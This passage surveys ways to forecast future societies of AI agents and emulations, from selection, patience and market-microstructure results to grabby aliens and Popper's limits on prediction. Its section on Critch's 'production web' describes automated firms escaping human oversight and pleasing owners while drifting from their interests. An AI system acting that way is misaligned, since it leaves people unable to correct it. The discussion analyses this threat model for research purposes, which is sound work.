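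Selection by people can also produce agents that serve nobody well. In *An Economy of AI Agents*, Hadfield and Koh (2025) discuss people who choose the preferences of the AI agents that bargain for them. Suppose a buyer and a seller stand to gain $100 between them from a deal. If the buyer's agent refuses to accept less than $70 and the seller's agent will take whatever it can get, the buyer gains $70. If the seller then switches to an agent that also insists on $70, the demands total $140 and there is no deal. Hadfield and Koh warn of this kind of race to the bottom. They treat which preferences evolution would favour in AI agents as a separate question for economists to study.

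### Competing now and spending later

In the growth example, the 9% type's share shrank because it spent some of its income every period. Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, credits Carl Shulman (2012) and Paul Christiano (2013) with pointing out that it could have postponed its spending. If it had reinvested everything for 756 periods, it would have kept its 99.9% share and ended up with about 1,000 times as much to spend as it had after growing at 9%. It would have given up only its earlier spending, which came to about a ninth of that smaller amount. An agent that cares how much it achieves but not when should therefore compete as hard as any rival and pursue its values later.

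Shulman imagined two civilisations settling the universe, one that wants to fill it with happy people and one that wants only to expand. Their probes can behave in the same way until they run out of new places to reach. The first civilisation's probes must also carry instructions for what to do then, but these would be tiny compared with the other information a probe must carry. If the instructions slowed a probe by one part in a trillion, it would be a hundredth of a light year behind after ten billion light years. The race also can't go on for ever, because the expansion of the universe puts all but a limited number of galaxies out of reach.

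Christiano concluded that selection favours patience but otherwise has little effect on what agents value. He argued that evolution has not worked this way so far because animals seldom plan far ahead and parents cannot pass on their exact values to their children. Software might be able to do both. If so, competition would eventually remove agents that care mostly about their own near future and leave those that care about the distant future, whatever their reason. A forecaster could then predict that the survivors would be patient, but not what their long-term goals would be.

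The reply depends on several conditions, including secure property. Once the patient agents start spending, a rival that keeps investing in weapons could rob them. Bostrom had argued that theft would tend to favour agents that cared only about growth, since they would be more productive.

The patient agents' goals must also stay the same while they wait. Error-correcting codes can make copying almost perfectly reliable, but Bostrom points out that goals might still change as agents learn, acquire new abilities or combine parts of their minds. If 0.1% of the patient agents' resources passed each period to successors who had forgotten the original aim, less than half would remain after 756 periods. Finally, the agents must be able to tell when the race is over. If a little more investment always seemed worthwhile, they would never start spending.

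Even if all this goes right, some values would still disappear. A fortune spent in a billion years is worth nothing to someone who wants to enjoy life now. Hanson similarly argues in *On Evolved Values* that people may decide to pursue the values they have instead of competing to reproduce, but must then accept that tendencies like theirs will become a declining part of the future.

Christiano expected the patient agents' values to be fairly good by his own standards. Crawford (2024), in *Should we expect the future to be good?*, replies that fanatics can be patient too. He models the competition with the replicator equation, a standard tool of evolutionary game theory:

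dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ(fᵢ − f̄)

Here xᵢ is group i's share of the population, fᵢ is the rate at which the group spreads, and f̄ is the population's average rate. A group's share rises whenever the group spreads faster than average. Crawford starts with 1% of people who care about the distant future and broadly share Christiano's values, 0.2% who are fanatics, and 98.8% who care mainly about the present. Their rates are 1.5, 1.8 and 1. The first group grows to just over 20% of the population, because at first it spreads faster than nearly everyone else. As the fanatics become numerous, they raise the average above 1.5, and the first group's share then falls towards zero.

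Crawford finds it equally implausible that one fanatical group would always spread faster than Christiano's allies and that those allies would always outpace every such group. The allies may be better at cooperating and at working out what is true, but fanatics recruit well in times of fear and are more willing to seize power. He concludes that we have no principled way to put probabilities on the outcome. His objection doesn't refute the argument about patience, but it shows that we can infer little from it about an agent's other values.

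### What could stop competition from deciding

All these predictions assume that competition continues long enough to decide the outcome. Assadi calls the result an "evolutionary future", in which competition takes the world in a direction almost nobody would have chosen. His main historical example is the rise of farming. Early farmers were less well nourished and had more diseases than hunter-gatherers, but farming fed more people from the same land. Farmers therefore tended to win when the two groups fought over territory, and after thousands of years nearly everyone farmed.

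Many practices today seem to be competitive handicaps. Assadi's example is countries that restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels. He suggests that selection may be unusually weak now because people are far richer than they need to be to survive, and because technology changes too quickly for any set of practices to stay the best for long. If growth and invention slow, selection would have more time to act.

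Bostrom argued that only a singleton could control evolution. For example, it could tax agents that do nothing but work and grow, and subsidise those with lives worth living. A country that tried this alone would fall behind rivals that didn't. Assadi describes three conditions, any one of which could in principle prevent an evolutionary future.

The most obvious way to limit competition is a world government, which could ban practices that give an advantage but that nobody wants to see spread. It would also have to last, since one that broke up after a million years would have ruled for only a small part of the time that Earth will remain habitable.

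Independent powers might also coordinate without a government over them. Fishers in Alanya, Turkey, agreed in the 1970s to draw lots for fishing spots and move one spot along each day, and enforced the arrangement themselves. Agreements between rivals with advanced technology may be harder to check. In 2015 a programming contest asked entrants to write software for verifying nuclear disarmament that looked innocent but secretly let one side cheat. The winning program could count an object with very little fissile material as a warhead.

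The third condition is a defence so strong that a group can ignore its competitors. The people of the Andaman Islands could remain hunter-gatherers partly because, for a long time, farmers had no ships that could reach them. The reply from patience relies heavily on this condition, because agents that stop competing need a way to keep what they have.

If an evolutionary future is inevitable without any of these conditions, its probability must be at least the probability that all three are absent:

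P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defence, given neither of the others)

Assadi gives no estimates of his own. Someone who put the three probabilities at 60%, 70% and 50% would get a minimum of 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 21%. Adding a 20% chance that humanity would first go extinct or lose control to AI would lower the figure to about 17%. To bring the minimum below 1% with three equal probabilities, someone would have to think each condition at least 78% likely, even if the earlier ones had failed.

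The true probability could be higher, because a world government might exist and still fail to control competition. But the calculation gives a minimum only if competition would decide the outcome when none of the three conditions held. Assadi presents this as an assumption, which readers may or may not share. For example, an endless series of new technologies might keep changing which practices were best, so that none had time to take over.

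### Inferring what distant agents value

Selection can also provide evidence about existing agents that nobody can observe. In *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, Oesterheld (2017) argues that we may have reason to cooperate with some agents even if they are in parts of the universe so remote that we could never exchange a signal with them.

Oesterheld's argument starts with a game for 20 people who cannot communicate. Each can either give every other player $2 or take $5 for themselves. Taking the $5 pays better whatever the others do, but each player gets $38 if everyone gives and only $5 if everyone takes. He thinks that players who know they reason alike should give, because each player's choice is evidence of what the others will choose. He applies the same reasoning to distant agents who think as we do. If we do things they would value, that is evidence that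 they are doing things we would value.

To act on this, we need some idea of what these agents value. Oesterheld believes that we can get at least weak evidence, and that the most important sources are evolutionary psychology and the study of cultural evolution. For instance, intelligence may be most likely to evolve in social animals that raise their young. If so, concern for offspring and a habit of returning favours would be common across the universe, whereas a taste for sugar might depend on what grew nearby.

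Inferring distant agents' values from evolution is weak partly because we have seen evolution produce a technological species only once, so we can't easily tell which of our values are typical and which are accidents. The inference also works best for creatures that evolved. If most distant agents are machines, their values may depend on what their makers wanted and how well the makers built them, and evolution would be evidence only about the makers.

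## Reasoning from constraints instead of motives

An analyst who can infer nothing about agents' values may still know some of the limits on what they can do. Agents can't spend money they don't have, for example, or send messages faster than light. Selection may take many generations to determine which agents are left, but these limits apply to every agent from the start.

### Shoppers who choose at random

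The economist Gary Becker gave the classic example in *Irrational Behavior and Economic Theory* (1962). Economists usually assume that people choose what they like best among the things they can afford, and use this assumption to explain why people buy less of a good when its price rises. Becker showed that people who chose at random would also buy less on average.

Suppose many agents each have a budget of 100 to spend on energy and data storage, which both cost 1 per unit. An agent can buy any amount of energy from 0 to 100 units, and the rest of its budget goes to storage. *Becker random behavior and the as-if defense of rational choice theory* (Moscati and Tubaro, 2011) describes Becker's consumers as picking from such a range with every point equally likely. If the agents choose this way, they buy 50 units of energy on average. If the price of energy then doubles to 2, no agent can buy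 more than 50 units, and the average falls to 25.

Every point need not be equally likely. Peck (2006), in *A Quick Look at Becker's Irrational Consumer*, gives a more general formula. If the agents have a budget of I, spend an average share ᾱ of it on energy and pay a price p per unit, then

average purchase = ᾱ × I / p

If agents with budgets of 100 spend an average of 80% on energy, they buy an average of 80 units at a price of 1 and 40 at a price of 2. This calculation relies on the behavioural assumption that the share does not change with the price, which Peck (2004) makes explicit in *Teaching the Law of Downward Sloping Demand and Irrational Behavior*. Agents who spent half of their budgets on energy at the old price and everything at the new one would buy 50 units both times.

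Average energy use falls from 50 to 25 partly because more expensive energy makes everyone poorer. To remove that effect, we can suppose each agent's budget rises to 150, just enough to buy the old average of 50 units of each good. Random agents can now buy up to 75 units of energy, and they buy 37.5 on average, still less than 50. Becker also considered inert consumers, which *The economic consequences of homo economicus* (Calnitsky and Dupuy-Spencer, 2013) describes as trying to repeat their previous choices. An inert agent that used to buy 30 units of energy and 70 of storage needs 130 to buy the same again, which is within its budget. One that used to buy 80 units of energy can no longer afford them, even if it buys nothing else. So the price rise forces some inert agents to use less energy and none to use more.

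These predictions are about averages. Peck simulated 43 random shoppers with budgets of 100, who bought an average of 42.6 units at a price of 1, 22.7 at a price of 2 and 14.5 at a price of 4. But of the 14 shoppers whose purchases he lists, 4 bought less when the price fell from 2 to 1. A single random shopper has a one-in-four chance of buying more after the price doubles. If a million shoppers were copies that always made the same choice, total purchases would also have a one-in-four chance of rising.

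### A market of random traders

The economist Israel Kirzner objected that Becker had not removed rationality from the market. In Langlois's account of the exchange (*Irrational Behavior and Rational Addiction*, 2009), Becker's consumers took prices as given, so somebody else had to set them, presumably firms that noticed changes and responded rationally.

Three decades later, Gode and Sunder's *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders* (1993) reported an experiment in which random traders set the prices themselves. The experiment replaced the human traders in a double auction with "zero-intelligence" programs. In a double auction, buyers announce bids, sellers announce offers, and a trade happens when a bid meets an offer. The programs chose bids and offers at random, except that a buyer could not pay more than the item was worth to it and a seller could not accept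 less than its cost.

Gode and Sunder measured efficiency, the share of the possible gains from trade that the traders achieved. The restriction alone raised it close to 100%. They concluded that the efficiency of a double auction comes largely from its structure and does not depend on the traders' motivation, intelligence or learning.

A small market shows why random traders can do so well. Two buyers value an item at 10 and 6, and two sellers have costs of 4 and 8. The best result is for the first buyer to trade with the first seller, for a gain of 6. If each buyer bids at random between zero and its own value, the first outbids the second 70% of the time, so the most valuable trade is also the most likely to happen first. In the worst case, the first buyer trades with the second seller and the second buyer with the first seller. Each trade then gains 2, so the market still achieves 67%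 of the best possible gain.

*Is individual rationality essential to market price formation* argues that these traders are more rational than they look, because they accept only trades that leave them better off. This is a serious objection to the claim that motives don't matter. A budget alone would not stop a buyer with 100 in the bank from bidding 20 for an item it values at 6. The experiment therefore assumes a little about what traders want, though far less than economists usually do.

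The result for prices is weaker than that for efficiency. *Zero is Not Enough* (Cliff and Bruten, 1997) showed that the average price among zero-intelligence traders can be far from the theoretical equilibrium when supply and demand have different shapes, and that simple probability calculations predict the gap. Suppose every buyer values an item at 100, every seller has a cost of 50, and there are more sellers than buyers. Sellers who wanted the business would undercut one another until the price reached 50. Random sellers never ask for less than 50 and usually ask for more, so the average price stays above 50. Cliff and Bruten's own traders, which used an elementary form of machine learning, behaved much more like people.

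In this example every trade creates a gain of 50 whatever the price, so the market can be perfectly efficient even if buyers get much less than they would if the sellers competed. Sunder (2022), in *Importance of Being Intelligent*, distinguishes market outcomes that are robust to the traders' intelligence from those that are sensitive to it. A forecaster who knew only the rules of this market could predict the total gain but not how the traders would divide it.

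### Processes that continue whoever takes part

Constraints can also come from how agents respond to one another. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, a March 2021 post by the AI researcher Andrew Critch, describes processes that tend to reach the same result whichever agents carry out the steps. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. Someone is always leading, though who leads may change along the way. It may even be easier to persuade the whole group to eat elsewhere than to persuade one member to leave it.

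Critch's main example is the "production web". Companies adopt software that does the work of managers, and those that refuse fall behind. The most automated companies trade mainly with one another, too fast for human banks and regulators to follow. They sell people so many cheap goods that it is hard to argue in court that they do any harm. By the time people realise that the companies' objectives are incompatible with human survival, they depend on the companies too much to stop them. Industry eventually uses up or destroys the farmland, drinking water and oxygen that people need and machines don't.

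He then changes the details, so that in one version software replaces engineers before managers, and in another the banks automate and keep up, but both end the same way. Competitive pressure acts as a control loop in every version because it rewards whoever automates next. He tells a similar story about two countries that deter each other with threats of annihilation. A false alarm destroys both, whether machines retaliate automatically or people retaliate on the machines' instructions.

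If Critch is right, making particular AI systems safe or shutting down particular companies may not be enough, because others would take over their roles. He recommends giving all the agents strong preferences against human extinction and changing the system so that it puts less pressure on them to compete.

Paul Christiano objected that competition explains why companies would produce as much as possible, but not why their owners would lose the benefit. Like the patient agents in his earlier argument, a company whose AI systems really served its shareholders could compete now and spend later. It also wouldn't need to give up much. Christiano imagined someone who saves 95% of their income in a world where the average is 99%, and guessed that their share would fall by about half while the economy grew 10,000-fold. If wealth grows in proportion to saving, the loss is closer to a third.

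Critch replied that boards of directors would tell their automated chief executives to stop consulting them, because consultation slows a company down. Each board would want the others to end this practice, but none would dare to end it first. Christiano answered that a system that keeps its owners happy for the moment while drifting away from what they want is a standard example of misalignment. Carl Shulman added that if AI advisers were honest enough to warn governments of approaching extinction, governments would have every reason to intervene, and that the few leading powers are strong enough to do so.

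The exchange narrows what Critch's stories establish. They show that the result need not depend on which company automates first or which profession loses its jobs, but it does depend on the systems' goals and on whether their owners can make agreements.

### Physical limits on unknown powers

Budgets can also fail to constrain agents. *Of Microfoundations (In Memoriam Gary Becker)* (2018), a post on the blog Three-Toed Sloth, points out that consumers' budgets depend on capitalism's institutions and that different institutions would lead to a different economics. An agent that could steal energy or forge money would not have to choose between energy and storage. Physical laws are safer premises for a forecast about agents of unknown power because nobody has to enforce those laws.

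Energy is one such limit. Humanity uses about 2 × 10¹³ watts, and the Sun emits about 4 × 10²⁶. Hanson's em economy doubles every month. If its energy use started at humanity's current level and doubled as fast, it would need the Sun's entire output after about 44 months. After that, the economy could keep growing only by getting more value from each unit of energy or by reaching other stars.

The speed of light limits how much growth expansion into space could support. Agents that spread out from Earth can control at most a sphere whose radius grows at that speed, so its volume grows with the cube of time. Between the fourth and eighth years of expansion, the sphere's maximum volume would grow by a factor of 8, while an economy that doubled every month would grow by a factor of about 3 × 10¹⁴. Growth that fast must therefore end soon, whatever the agents want.

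The speed of light also limits how agents can organise themselves. The Milky Way is about 100,000 light years across, so a government at one edge would wait at least 200,000 years for a reply from the other. It could not manage distant colonies from day to day, but it might shape their behaviour if every colony carried the same instructions from the start.

Erasing information also takes a minimum amount of energy. The physicist Rolf Landauer argued in 1961 that erasing one bit must release at least a certain amount of heat, about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature. Room-temperature computers that used all the Sun's energy could therefore erase no more than about 10⁴⁷ bits per second, whatever their design. But colder computers could erase more, and a computer that reversed its steps instead of erasing information could in principle avoid releasing this heat. An analyst who treated 10⁴⁷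 bits per second as a limit on thought would be assuming that future engineers must build computers as we do.

### The grabby aliens model

Analysts can make more detailed predictions by combining physical limits with observations. In *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021) try to estimate where alien civilisations are and when we might meet them. They call a civilisation "grabby" if it expands at a steady speed, visibly changes the regions it controls and loses them only to another grabby civilisation.

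The model has three parameters. Two of them, n and k, determine how the chance that a grabby civilisation has started in a given region rises with the time t since the Big Bang:

chance of a start by time t = (t/k)ⁿ

This applies until another civilisation takes the region. The third parameter, s, is the speed of expansion, which is the same for all grabby civilisations in the model.

The power n is the number of "hard steps" that, in one theory, life must pass through, each of which would usually take much longer than a planet remains habitable. On planets where all the steps happen in time, the steps and the time left over at the end should have the same average length. Earth will be habitable for complex life for about 5.4 billion years in total, and about 1.1 billion of those remain, which suggests about four hard steps. But life appeared within about 0.4 billion years, which suggests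 12 or 13. Hanson and colleagues use 6 as their middle estimate for n and treat 3 to 12 as plausible.

If the power n is high, humanity looks surprisingly early. With n at 6, a planet that stays habitable ten times as long as another has a million times the chance of producing advanced life. Some stars last about 2,000 times as long as the Sun, so most advanced life should appear long after today. Grabby civilisations would explain why we are here already. Once they have filled the universe, no new civilisation can arise in empty space, so any that sees an empty sky must have arisen before then.

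To estimate the timescale k, Hanson and colleagues assume that today is a typical date for a grabby civilisation to begin. They argue this is reasonable even if humanity never becomes one. Similarly, someone on an unfamiliar planet who can tell that they could jump 1.3 metres has learned something about its gravity without jumping.

The estimate of the expansion speed, s, comes from the fact that we see no alien civilisations. Suppose a civilisation starts 100 million light years away and expands at half the speed of light. Its light reaches us after 100 million years and its ships after 200 million, so we could see it coming for 100 million years. At 90% of the speed of light, we could see it coming for only about 11 million years. If grabby civilisations were common and slow, we would probably see huge regions that they had changed. We don't, so Hanson and colleagues infer that grabby civilisations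 expand at more than half the speed of light.

With these estimates, the model predicts that grabby civilisations already control 40% to 50% of the universe. Each will eventually control between about 100,000 and 30 million galaxies, if civilisations stop expanding where they meet. Our descendants could meet one in roughly 200 million to 2 billion years.

Hanson and colleagues describe individual motives as "mostly irrelevant" to such expansion. Species, cultures and organisations on Earth have tended to move into empty territory when they could, and the groups that did so spread. They also expect the distances between stars to make it hard for a civilisation to agree to stop. The model doesn't cover what grabby civilisations do inside their borders, or whether they fight or make peace when they meet. But grabby civilisations by definition never stop expanding voluntarily, so the model still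 depends on somebody continuing to want to expand, or on competition continuing to replace those who don't.

Some astronomers would reject the puzzle that the model solves, because humanity may not be early if planets around small, long-lived stars are uninhabitable. Hanson and colleagues reply that the usual reasons for thinking these planets uninhabitable, such as stellar flares and one side always facing the star, rely on the assumption that advanced life must develop much as it did on Earth. Ocean worlds, for example, might avoid most of these problems.

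The speed estimate depends on expansion being visible. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) argues that machines might spread without obvious signs, in which case the empty sky is weak evidence that nobody is expanding. Hanson and colleagues accept that the changes might be too subtle for us to have noticed. The model could then no longer estimate speed from the empty sky, and astronomers might look for faint circular borders between occupied and unoccupied regions.

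Treating our own date as typical is also controversial. *On the Likelihood of Observing Extragalactic Civilizations* (2020) compares two approaches. The self-sampling assumption treats us as a random pick from a class of civilisations. We must then decide how typical our date is, and the estimated number of expanding civilisations changes if we suppose we arrived late instead of at the average time. The self-indication assumption treats our not existing as the alternative to our seeing what we see, so it favours theories that predict more observers. The grabby aliens model therefore depends more on a philosophical dispute about how to treat our own existence as evidence than on guesses about alien psychology.

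### Explaining an absence

People often explain the empty sky by saying that advanced civilisations lose interest in expanding or come to think it wrong. If there are many independent civilisations, this explanation works only if it is true of nearly all of them. Suppose 1,000 civilisations could expand, and each has a 99% chance of staying at home. The chance that all of them stay is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about one in 23,000. For even a 50% chance of an empty sky, each civilisation's chance of expanding could be no more than about one in 1,400.

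The argument also applies within a civilisation, because one faction with a ship may be enough. Hanson argues similarly about wages that copies of one capable person willing to work for little could fill every vacancy. A forecast that something will never happen needs a reason that covers every agent, because a single willing and able agent is enough to make it happen.

A constraint can explain why no civilisation has reached us, however varied their motives are. For example, none could arrive if interstellar travel were impossible. *Conflict between anthropic reasoning and observation* considers the possibility that only an infinitesimal share of civilisations ever grow large, but finds it unclear what would stop the rest. It also suggests that the reasoning that led us to expect to belong to a large civilisation may be wrong.

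The argument is weaker when there are few civilisations or when they are not independent. If there are only three, and each independently has a 99% chance of staying at home, there is a 97% chance that they all do. Many civilisations might also share a motive, for instance if they all built AI systems that reached the same conclusion about expansion. Or the first civilisation to expand might prevent the others from doing so, and its motives would then matter a great deal.

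Rarity can also explain the absence of aliens in our galaxy, without assuming that they lack interest in expansion. By Hanson and colleagues' middle estimate, we should expect even one other civilisation to have ever existed here only if there are more than 10,000 quiet civilisations for every grabby one. Anyone who thinks humanity is typical and has a better than one-in-10,000 chance of becoming grabby should therefore expect that we are the first in the galaxy.

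### How good life would be

Economists often infer how well off people are from what they buy, by assuming that people choose what is best for them. *Of Microfoundations (In Memoriam Gary Becker)* argues that Becker's result undermines this inference. If shoppers who choose at random also buy less of a good when its price rises, that pattern is no evidence that people are getting what they want. Calnitsky and Dupuy-Spencer likewise conclude that economists who give up the assumption of rationality can still claim that markets are orderly, but not that they are optimal.

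The same formula would apply whether the agents who cut their energy purchases from 50 units to 25 used the energy to enjoy music, to torture one another or to run machines that feel nothing. Gode and Sunder's programs achieved nearly all the possible gains from trade, but the experimenters had assigned the values that defined those gains, and the programs did not benefit from them. A society of such traders would score close to 100% for efficiency even though no one in it was better off.

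The grabby aliens model has the same gap on a larger scale. It estimates how many galaxies a civilisation will control, but an empire of contented people and one of miserable slaves would fit it equally well if they expanded at the same speed. Limits on energy and computation can cap how many minds of a given design such a civilisation could run, and therefore its total happiness and its total suffering, but we cannot infer from those limits which to expect.

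## The case that such societies cannot be analysed

Physical limits and budgets do not settle most questions about a future society, and some writers doubt that any method could. They argue from the superiority of future minds, discoveries that nobody can foresee, theorems about rational agents, and the way values change.

### Minds greater than ours

The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, expected technology to produce superhuman intelligence within thirty years. He called this the Singularity, a point where "our models must be discarded". He said that science-fiction writers had already met "an opaque wall across the future". They had once set their wildest fantasies millions of years ahead, but careful extrapolation now led to the unknowable much sooner.

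Vinge distinguishes faster minds from better ones. He doubts that a dog's mind would reach any human insight even if it ran for a thousand subjective years. He calls a human-level mind that only runs faster "weakly superhuman", a term that fits most of Hanson's ems. Strongly superhuman minds might copy and merge pieces of themselves, and grow or shrink to suit the problem. Vinge thinks even our ideas of good and evil might not fit such a world, because they assume separate, stable minds that exchange little information.

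The argument that such societies cannot be analysed is strongest for predictions of particular actions. Anyone who could work out exactly what a much more intelligent agent would do next could do the same, and would therefore be just as intelligent.

The best reply is in *Belief in Intelligence*, by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. He can't predict the moves of the chess champion Garry Kasparov. He could only guess the move that looked best to him, and he would guess the same move for a weaker grandmaster in the same position. But he can predict that Kasparov will beat the weaker grandmaster. Similarly, a visitor being driven to the airport by a friend may be unable to predict a single turn but still be confident that the car will get there. Chess ratings quantify this kind of confidence. A player rated 400 points above an opponent should score about 91% of the available points, and this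 forecast doesn't require knowing any of the moves.

These predictions require knowing what the agent wants as well as how capable it is. The visitor, for example, has to know that the friend is trying to reach the airport. An analyst who knew only that an agent was vastly capable could predict that it would get what it wanted, but not what that was. And if two players as good as Kasparov meet, knowing their ability doesn't help predict which of them will win. Yudkowsky's reply therefore works best for one dominant agent with a known goal, and much less well for a society of equals.

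Greater intelligence also makes some predictions less reliable. We can be more confident that a more intelligent agent will find a way to get what it wants, but less confident that it will fail to break a code or escape from a building.

In an email discussion of Vinge's ideas, Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998) considered whether future minds would be as far beyond us as we are beyond insects. Hal Finney pointed out that insects predict some human behaviour quite well. A butterfly has no idea why anyone would collect butterflies, but it avoids large animals, some of which do want to catch it. Lice and cockroaches have an equally crude model of people and thrive among them. We might likewise predict a few simple things about superhuman minds without understanding their thoughts.

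However, insects' instincts come from many generations of natural selection, and we have had no comparable experience of superhuman minds. Those instincts also fail when people make something new, as they do for moths around electric lamps.

When Vinge joined the discussion, he stated his claim more modestly. He wrote that superhuman intelligence would make progress "qualitatively less understandable" than past advances. He ranked several scenarios by likelihood, though he called it foolish to bet on them. Although his original essay describes an opaque wall across the future, it also predicts that competition would defeat laws against building advanced machines, because the machines would give their owners too great an advantage.

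### Discoveries nobody can know in advance

The philosopher Karl Popper had an argument that would apply even if nobody ever became more intelligent. In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957) he attacked "historicism", his name for the belief that we can predict the course of history by finding its laws or trends. McDonough (2021), in *Popper's Argument against Spengler's "Historicism"*, takes the argument from Popper's preface. Its core is two premises and a conclusion:

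1. The growth of knowledge strongly influences human history.
2. No rational or scientific method can predict how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. Therefore, nobody can predict the future course of human history.

McDonough illustrates the argument with Thomas Malthus, who expected population to outgrow the food supply and cause mass starvation. Malthus could not have known what people would later learn about growing food and controlling population.

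Popper defended the second premise, that we cannot predict future knowledge, by saying that if we knew tomorrow's discoveries today, they would be today's knowledge. Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* objects that this is true only by definition and so can't prove that any such discoveries lie ahead, though it concedes that they probably do. It also mentions that the premise can be weakened, because we can sometimes predict roughly what people will learn without learning it first. For example, some people in the early twentieth century foresaw television without knowing how to build one.

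Popper also claimed to have a formal proof that no predictor can predict its own future results. If so, no society can predict its own future knowledge. An advanced society could still predict the discoveries of a less advanced one, just as a physics teacher can predict what pupils will learn next year. But today's forecasters are in the position of the less advanced society, so this exception does not help them.

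Popper did not reject all social prediction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains that he distinguished conditional predictions ("if X happens, Y will happen") from unconditional prophecies ("Y will happen"). Astronomers can prophesy eclipses because the solar system is isolated, stable and repetitive, but modern society is not isolated, stable or repetitive. In his preface, quoted in the blog post *Can we predict the future course of history?*, Popper adds that his argument rules out predicting historical developments only to the extent that the growth of knowledge may influence them.

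Much of the work on future societies is conditional in Popper's sense. Hanson, for example, works out what would happen to wages if ems were cheap to copy and nobody effectively limited copying. He doesn't need to know how anyone will learn to make an em, so Popper's argument does not refute his.

But the argument about wages assumes that no discovery after ems arrive will change the result. Suppose each year of research has a 0.1% chance of producing such a discovery. At human speed, the forecast has a 99% chance of lasting ten years. If ems do the research at 1,000 times human speed, each calendar year contains 1,000 years of research, and the forecast's chance of lasting one calendar year is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. A conditional forecast is safest if little research happens in the period it covers or if its conclusion does not depend on later discoveries. The speed of light, for example,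 will limit communication unless someone overturns a very well-tested part of physics.

Popper's distinction between laws and trends is a stronger objection to some of the other forecasts. A trend may reverse when the conditions that produced it change, so it can't support a prediction by itself. The historical shift to ever larger political units that Bostrom describes is such a trend, and so are the jumps in growth from which Hanson extrapolates. Both have some value as evidence, but a forecast based on either needs an explanation of why the trend would continue among very different agents.

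Forecasts can also change what they describe. McDonough notes that capitalists could read Marx, learn what he thought would destroy capitalism and try to prevent it. Emulations or AI systems could do the same with forecasts about themselves.

### What rational consumers can demand

An economist might hope to avoid these problems by assuming only that agents are rational, but this assumption turns out to rule out very little about their behaviour as a group. Suppose each agent starts with some goods and trades them at the going prices for the combination it likes best. Its excess demand for a good is the amount it wants minus the amount it already has. Write p for the list of prices, zᵢ(p) for agent i's excess demands, and

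Z(p) = z₁(p) + z₂(p) + … + zₙ(p)

for the total. If the agents have ordinary preferences, meaning that they want more of everything and prefer mixtures to extremes, Z has three properties. It changes without sudden jumps as prices change. Doubling every price leaves it the same, so Z(2p) = Z(p), and likewise for any other multiple. And the value of everything agents want to buy equals the value of everything they want to sell, so p · Z(p) = 0.

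Between 1972 and 1974 the economists Hugo Sonnenschein, Rolf Mantel and Gérard Debreu proved that rationality implies almost nothing else about the total. In Debreu's version, take any function F with these three properties, and consider only prices at which no good is almost free compared with the others. If there are L goods, it is always possible to find L rational consumers for whom

Z(p) = F(p) at all those prices

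Almost any pattern of total demand could come from some set of rational consumers. Total demand for energy might rise when energy becomes more expensive, and supply and demand might balance at several prices.

A simple market shows how badly this can affect a forecast. As in an earlier example, suppose a task takes one unit of energy and one hour of computing. One agent owns 100 units of energy, another owns 100 hours of computing, and each wants to complete as many of its own tasks as it can. If a unit of energy costs the same as an hour of computing, each agent can do 50 tasks. If energy costs four times as much, its owner can do 80 tasks and the other agent 20. If it costs a quarter as much, the numbers are reversed. At any positive price, the two agents together want exactly the 100 units of energy available. We know what both agents want and how they would respond to any price, but we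 still can't predict how many tasks each will complete.

Restrictions on preferences can restore the prediction. Suppose the same agents can replace some energy with computing and always spend half their budgets on each. The owner of the energy keeps 50 units whatever the price, and the other agent buys 50/p units, where p is the price of energy in hours of computing. They want 100 units in total only if p is 1. More generally, only one set of relative prices can balance supply and demand if a rise in the price of any good increases demand for all the others. Economists call such goods "gross substitutes". Another useful restriction is that everyone would spend an extra dollar in the same way, which is also the condition that justifies a representative agent.

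Becker's random shoppers are also a partial answer. If many agents chose at random from what they could afford, they would on average spend half their budgets on each good, so the price that balanced this market would again be close to 1.

None of these restrictions follows from rationality. Sandberg doubted that the social sciences had enough universal rules to say much about ems, and the theorem supports him by showing how little rationality, one of the most general rules, implies. But a forecaster might justify a restriction without knowing the agents' final goals. For example, whether computing can replace energy depends on how machines work, which engineers may be able to find out.

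The theorem also assumes that the analyst sees only prices and totals. In 1996 the economists Donald Brown and Rosa Matzkin showed that when individual incomes are known too, some combinations of prices, incomes and total supplies are impossible if all consumers are rational. A pattern of demand that fits some set of rational consumers may still be unlikely, since those consumers might have very strange tastes.

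### Equilibria in repeated games

Strategic interaction can leave the outcome just as uncertain. Suppose two agents meet every day, and each can share its energy or hoard it. If both share, they get 3 units each, and if both hoard, they get 1 each. If only one hoards, it gets 5 and the other gets nothing. In this prisoner's dilemma, each agent gets more on any single day by hoarding, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if they both shared than if they both hoarded.

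Now suppose they expect to meet for ever, and that each day matters δ times as much to them as the day before, where δ is between 0 and 1. Both could follow the rule "share until the other hoards, then hoard for ever". An agent that always shares then gets a total value of 3/(1 − δ). One that hoards today gets 5 now and 1 on every later day. Sharing is at least as good if

3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ), which means δ ≥ 1/2

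So sharing for ever is an equilibrium for patient agents. Hoarding for ever is also an equilibrium, because an agent that shared alone would be worse off.

There are unequal equilibria too. Suppose both agents share on odd days, but only the second shares on even days, and any departure from this pattern makes both hoard forever. The first agent gets an average of 4 units a day and the second gets 1.5. If δ is 0.9, the second agent will keep to the pattern, since departing from it would soon leave it with 1 unit a day. Swapping the roles gives another equilibrium, and other patterns give many more.

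Game theorists call the general result the "folk theorem" because they knew of it before anyone published it. Let mᵢ be the amount per round that agent i can secure even if all the others do their worst. In this game it is 1 unit. Now take any list of average payoffs v₁, v₂, …, vₙ that the agents could produce by some pattern of play. If

vᵢ > mᵢ for every agent i

and the agents are patient enough, then in two-player games, and under mild conditions in larger ones, some equilibrium gives them those payoffs. In the energy game, this allows either agent to average anything from just over 1 unit a day to just under 4⅓.

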